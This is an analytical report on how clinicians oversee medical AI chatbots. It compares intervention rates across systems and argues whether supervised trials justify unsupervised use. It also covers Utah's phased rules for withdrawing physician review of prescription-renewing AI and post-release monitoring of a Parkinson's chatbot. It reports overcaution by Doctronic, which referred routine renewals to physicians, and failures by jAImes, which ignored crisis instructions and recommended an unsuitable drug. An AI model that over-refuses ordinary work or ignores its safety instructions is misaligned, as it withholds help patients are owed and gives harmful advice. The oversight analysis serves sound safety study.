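| System | Tested with | When the clinician sees the exchange | What the clinician can change | Reported count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE in Boston | Patients | As it happens | Speak to the patient or stop the chat | 0 stops and 3 remarks in 100 chats |
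| Dora in the UK | Patients | As it happens | Take over the call and decide on care | 7 of 202 calls not completed by Dora; 22 of 195 outcomes differed |
| Mo | Patients | Within 15 minutes of sending | Hide a message or take over | 3 of 1,265 messages hidden |
| Therabot | Patients | After sending | Contact the participant | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections among 106 people |
| Guardrailed AMIE | Actors | Before any advice goes out | Edit the advice or request a consultation | 4 of 60 draft messages not accepted |
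| Cedars-Sinai Connect | Patients | Before or during the video visit | All decisions on care | 199 of 461 visits differed |

Converted to percentages, the figures in the last column are 0.2% for Mo and 43% for Cedars-Sinai Connect, but they can't be used to compare the systems' safety because they measure different things. Mo's figure is the share of messages that a GP removed, while Cedars-Sinai Connect's is the share of visits in which a physician's decision differed in any detail from a suggestion that the physician may not have read.

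The way a team organises oversight can change the measured intervention rate even if the software makes the same errors. Suppose an agent holds 100 conversations and sends ten messages in each, and six conversations each contain one wrong statement that a clinician could easily correct. A live supervisor corrects three of the statements aloud, leaves the rest to the debrief and stops no conversations, so the stop rate is 0%. A reviewer who reads the messages after they are sent hides the six that contain errors, or 0.6% of the 1,000 messages. A physician who must approve a summary of each conversation corrects the six errors and rewrites 34 other summaries for style, so the edit rate is 40%.

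People probably intervene more readily when it is easy and part of the job. Mo's GPs could hide a message with one click, but then had to take over the chat. To intervene, a Boston supervisor had to interrupt a patient and a research session. G-AMIE's reviewers had the text open in an editor and were expected to improve it. Differences in intervention rates may therefore also reflect how convenient the tool was or how reluctant the supervisor was to step in.

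The patients also differed widely. Dora called people who had recovered from a routine operation, Therabot's participants had symptoms of mental illness, and Boston's patients had new complaints but had already passed triage. For g-AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues deliberately chose half of the cases from conditions that physician assistants are not expected to handle independently. Even within eye care, the review *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum* does not combine Dora's accuracy with that of another follow-up system, because the two looked for different problems.

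A fair comparison would require the same cases and the same definition of a dangerous error. Actors could play the cases with each system, and outside physicians could then read all the transcripts without knowing which oversight arrangement each system uses. The physicians would first count the dangerous errors, then check how many the responsible clinician had caught and whether the patient could have acted before the correction. An arrangement in which clinicians caught nine of ten errors within a minute would look better than one in which they caught one of ten, although its intervention rate would be nine times as high.

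## Whether supervised results support unsupervised use

A clinic that reads about the Boston trial may wonder whether it could run AMIE without a physician on the call. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Supervisors stopped no interview.
2. They would have stopped any dangerous interview.
3. Without supervisors, the patients and their conversations would be much the same.
4. The other safeguards would stay in place.

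If all four hold, the agent could apparently run without a supervisor. The trial's investigators do not argue this, but a reader who knows only the count of zero could easily conclude it.

### Testing the premises

The count of zero is well documented, but a hundred interviews are still compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

Nobody knows whether supervisors would have stopped every dangerous interview, because the team did not measure how many errors they miss. Severe harm would probably still have come to light, because nearly all the patients saw a clinician within days and researchers later read eight weeks of their records. These checks were less likely to reveal near misses, in which AMIE gave bad advice and the patient did not follow it, perhaps because a physician corrected it in the debrief.

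Supervisors also helped without stopping an interview, such as by telling one patient when to seek emergency care. Without the supervisor, that patient would have had only AMIE's advice about this.

A clinic could keep its patients similar to those in the AMIE trial by copying the entry rules, including triage by staff and the exclusion of patients with a known pregnancy or mental health complaints. But it would then serve only a small share of the patients who need appointments. Keeping the conversations similar is harder, because patients may type differently when no doctor is reading along.

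In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) studied jAImes, a German information chatbot that the public uses alone, and found that 42% of conversations consisted of a single message. This is partly because people ask an information service short questions. But a patient alone with AMIE could also leave after two messages, before AMIE had asked about anything dangerous.

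Removing the supervisor also removes the debrief. A clinic could keep the other safeguards (triage, tentative wording and the visit) and commit to them in writing, but it might not keep them for long. An AI interview before every visit saves a clinic little, and the large savings come only when the interview replaces some visits. After a year without safety incidents, a manager might well propose that patients with apparent colds skip the appointment, which is the main remaining chance to correct AMIE's mistakes.

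The software can also change over time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning about "scope creep" from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford. She argues that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it first received.

### Comparison with ordinary care

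Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need a standard of safety. That standard can't be freedom from error, because ordinary care doesn't meet it. Doctors miss diagnoses, and reviewers in the Cedars-Sinai study rated some physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. Patients who book an urgent visit in the usual way may also wait days without hearing from a clinician, and some search their symptoms online or ask a general chatbot. A fair test would compare how these patients do now with how they would do with an unsupervised AMIE. This comparison is probably the best argument for AMIE, since no clinician supervises these patients while they wait.

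Judging whether an agent is safe to use unsupervised requires counting the harm it prevents as well as the harm it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 10,000 patients come to harm because they wait too long to get help for a serious condition. An unsupervised agent persuades 12 of them to get help in time, but 5 other people who would have gone to hospital come to harm because it falsely reassures them. The number harmed falls from 20 to 13. A supervisor watching for dangerous conversations would record at most the 5 failures, so the agent would seem dangerous even though it had made patients safer overall. If it persuaded only 3 of the 20 and still falsely reassured the 5, the number harmed would rise to 22.

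Distinguishing these two agents requires a comparison with patients who did not use the agent, because supervisors' interventions cannot show the difference. The Boston trial had no such comparison group.

### The Included Health study

Google's randomised study with Included Health should supply that comparison. The study was awaiting ethics board approval when Google Research announced it in February 2026. Google planned to recruit consenting participants across the United States and compare AI in virtual care with standard clinical practice. It has since described the study as "ongoing" and has published no results.

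The announcement does not specify whether a physician will watch each conversation, read it afterwards or approve the advice before the patient receives it, and it gives no rule for stopping an interview or pausing the study. Included Health has published a safety framework in *NEJM Catalyst*, but it covers the company's own digital assistant.

If a physician watches every conversation, the study will compare supervised AI with ordinary care, and a good result would not settle whether the AI is safe without the physician. To test that directly, researchers could randomly assign patients to live supervision or to review straight after the chat, and compare harm in the two groups.

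Such a trial would have to be large. If 1% of patients came to harm under live supervision, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. Detecting a smaller rise, or a rise in a rarer harm, would take many more patients.

### What the investigators and outsiders conclude

The investigators' main claim is narrower than the argument that a lack of safety stops supports unsupervised use. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam conclude that AMIE can feasibly do this task under supervision, and they call the arrangement "conversationally safe". They want larger studies with controlled comparisons, and Brodeur expects future trials to show when one person could oversee many conversations. Marc Cohen, a co-author and the clinical chief of primary care at Beth Israel Deaconess, said in a press release quoted by TechTarget that he expects clinicians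 to stay involved, in a "triad" of patient, clinician and AI. Google still calls AMIE a research system that needs more study before clinical use.

The evidence supports most of these careful positions, but it is easy to leave out the word "supervised". Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam do so themselves at the end of their article, where they write that conversational AI can be "safe and helpful" in real care.

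All three physicians TechTarget quotes on the *Lancet* paper helped write the preprint, so their approval is not independent. Outside experts have commented on another AMIE study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which actors played patients over several visits. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) introduces their reactions by noting that reliance on simulations or past records limits the strength of the conclusions. The Boston trial partly avoids this limitation because its patients were real, but the objection to inferring that the system would be safe without supervision remains.

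Clinicians outside Google have argued more openly about removing the physician when discussing Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah. In AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors, who spend years in training and testing before they get a licence.

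### Removing supervision in steps

Hospitals already withdraw supervision from trainee doctors gradually. A new resident examines patients with a senior doctor in the room, later with one down the corridor, and eventually with one on call at home. The senior doctors decide this task by task, so a resident may treat pneumonia alone long before performing a difficult procedure alone. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare the Boston arrangement to the supervision of doctors in training, and Bressman, writing in *Health Affairs*, has proposed a licensing framework for AI.

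The comparison suggests a sequence for diagnostic agents. The thresholds below are invented, but a protocol would need some like them.

| Stage | What the physician does | Condition for advancing | Condition for going back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live watching | Follows every chat and debriefs the patient | 300 chats in a row without a stop for clinical harm, and outside readers find no dangerous error that the supervisor missed | Not applicable, but recruitment pauses after any error that could have killed someone |
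| Rapid review | Reads every chat within 15 minutes of its end and phones the patient if necessary | 1,000 chats in which no patient acts on dangerous advice before the review, and the alarm flags every urgent case | One patient acts on dangerous advice before the review |
| Sampled review with alarms | Reads every chat that sets off an alarm and a random tenth of the rest | None, because sampling continues | The alarm misses an emergency, or a reader finds a dangerous error |

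The team should test the software's alarm before relying on it to replace live supervision. While a supervisor still watches the chats to protect patients, the software could record when it would have raised an alarm, without showing this to the supervisor. The team could then compare this record with the judgements of the supervisor and an outside reader. Scripted emergencies played by actors would also be needed, since triage removes most real ones.

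Sampling alone would be a weak safeguard in a single practice. A clinic as busy as the one in Boston would hold about 180 urgent care interviews a month, and the physician would read 18 of them. If one interview in 200 contained a dangerous error that set off no alarm, the sample would include one about every eleven months. To find such errors sooner, several clinics could pool their samples, or the physician could read a larger share in the first months.

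Software also needs stricter rules than a resident does. A good resident phones for help when unsure, but AMIE's confidence rose during conversations whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. A developer can also replace the model, as Google did halfway through the Boston trial, and independence earned by one version may not be justified for the next. A new version should therefore return to live watching, perhaps for a shorter period if it differs little from the old one.

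### Utah's rule for ending physician review

Utah has put a sequence of this kind into a contract. State law lets the Utah Department of Commerce waive rules temporarily for companies that test AI products. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system went live around the turn of the year. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

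- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That would be much stricter than the threshold in the contract, which is set in patients rather than prescriptions.

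Utah's contract with Doctronic lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from April, adds that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but gives no numerical threshold. The rules for the phases include no condition for returning to an earlier phase, although the state can end the contract at any time.

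A later agreement with another company, Legion, does have pass marks. Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

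This rule is good at stopping systems that physicians often disagree with. Assuming requests are independent, a system that physicians would disagree with 4% of the time in the long run has less than a 3% chance of passing the first phase, compared with 89% for one they would disagree with 1% of the time. The rule is much weaker against rare, serious errors, because it counts a dangerous drug interaction and a minor objection to a blood test as one disagreement each. An error that affects one request in 1,000 has a 29% chance of not appearing in 1,250 requests, and the system can still pass if the error appears once.

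Doctronic's results after five months would not meet Legion's first pass mark. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals, including 65 that a physician would have held for more information. In the second phase, those 65 would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them. In the third phase, the monthly sample would include three to seven of them. Most would probably do no harm, since a missing test result often turns out to be normal. The Utah Department of Commerce's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rates the risk in the disagreements reported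 by then as minor to moderate at most. It mentions no serious incidents and no robust evidence of benefit so far.

The 91% also measures agreement based on the information the AI collected. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician reading its notes might approve a blood thinner as readily as the AI did.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That is a fair reason to continue the first phase, but it does not support the later phases, in which a physician no longer reads each renewal beforehand. AP reported in July that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills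 soon.

Bressman told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said the system had so far been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Both points can be right, because overcaution is a reassuring fault in a new system but is little evidence about the dangerous cases the system does not recognise.

### Why renewal is easier than diagnosis

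When Doctronic handles a renewal request, a clinician has already made a diagnosis, chosen a drug and set the dose. The system can check the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It can then only renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the patient to a physician. The contract restricts it to a list of 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. A reviewing physician can usually judge the result within minutes.

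AMIE starts with a new complaint and has no earlier decision to check. The possible diagnoses include any disease that could explain the symptoms, and in Boston researchers needed eight weeks of records to establish which was right. A pass mark for agreement would be hard to define, because two good doctors may list different possibilities for the same cough.

In Utah, AI renewals also go through a pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI and may refer it to a physician. Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the pharmacist can, according to a comment quoted in Drug Topics (2026). If AMIE ran unsupervised, its list of diagnoses would reach the patient without a professional seeing it first.

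Even so, renewals are not always routine. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the licensing board, told AP that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. He cited the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. A renewal can also require a diagnosis. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash while asking for a refill. Someone then has to work out whether the drug is the cause. If Utah's system handles such cases poorly, a diagnostic agent would probably do worse, because all of its cases start with symptoms that need explaining.

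### What monitoring after release can detect

The study of jAImes shows what a team can learn when the public uses a chatbot without a clinician present. A German Parkinson's foundation offers the chatbot free on its website. It bases its answers on 221 selected documents and is instructed not to interpret symptoms as a diagnosis or recommend changes to treatment. Lange and colleagues analysed all 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days, which ended in March 2026.

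After that period, a separate language model graded every conversation, rating 88.6% as good, 11.0% as partly adequate and 0.4% as inadequate. Clinicians then reviewed 224 conversations that the model had flagged or users had complained about, and specialists confirmed five critical events. Three involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In two of these, jAImes gave emergency contacts but otherwise responded poorly. In the third, a person wrote about suicide shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes gave no crisis contacts, although its instructions required an emergency response.

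These events were too rare for a small trial to reveal reliably. Three in 2,035 conversations is about one in 680, and a trial of 100 similar conversations would have had an 86% chance of containing none.

The most useful part of the study was a check of conversations that the model had rated as good. Two neurologists each read 50 of these 1,803 conversations and found critical errors in four of the 100. In one, jAImes had recommended an unsuitable drug for Parkinson's dementia. In another, it had mistaken one Parkinson's medicine for another. If the same rate applied to all 1,803, about 72 would contain such an error, with a plausible range from 29 to 177. Lange and colleagues do not make this extrapolation, and they warn against combining the four errors with the five flagged events into an overall rate. Still, the estimate suggests that automatic grading missed far more than it found,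 so a clinic that relied on alarms alone would have greatly overrated jAImes.

Monitoring of this kind improves the software for later users, but it could not help the person who wrote about suicide. Nobody read the conversations as they happened, and nobody could contact that person afterwards because the service is anonymous. The team revised the crisis instructions in March 2026 and confirmed that the same conversation now triggers the emergency response. In Boston, a physician on the call would have had to stop the interview and could have spoken to the patient immediately.

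Lange and colleagues also couldn't find out whether anyone took the unsuitable drug. Some of them had built or commissioned jAImes, although the specialists who judged the critical events had no such ties. They state that surveillance does not replace testing before release, and jAImes had been tested only informally before its release. They searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no earlier study that had monitored the safety of a public, unsupervised medical chatbot conversation by conversation.

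A clinic that released a diagnostic agent could do better than this, because it would know who its patients were. It could read the urgent chats the same day, phone anyone who had received bad advice, and check hospital records a week later for emergencies that the agent had missed.
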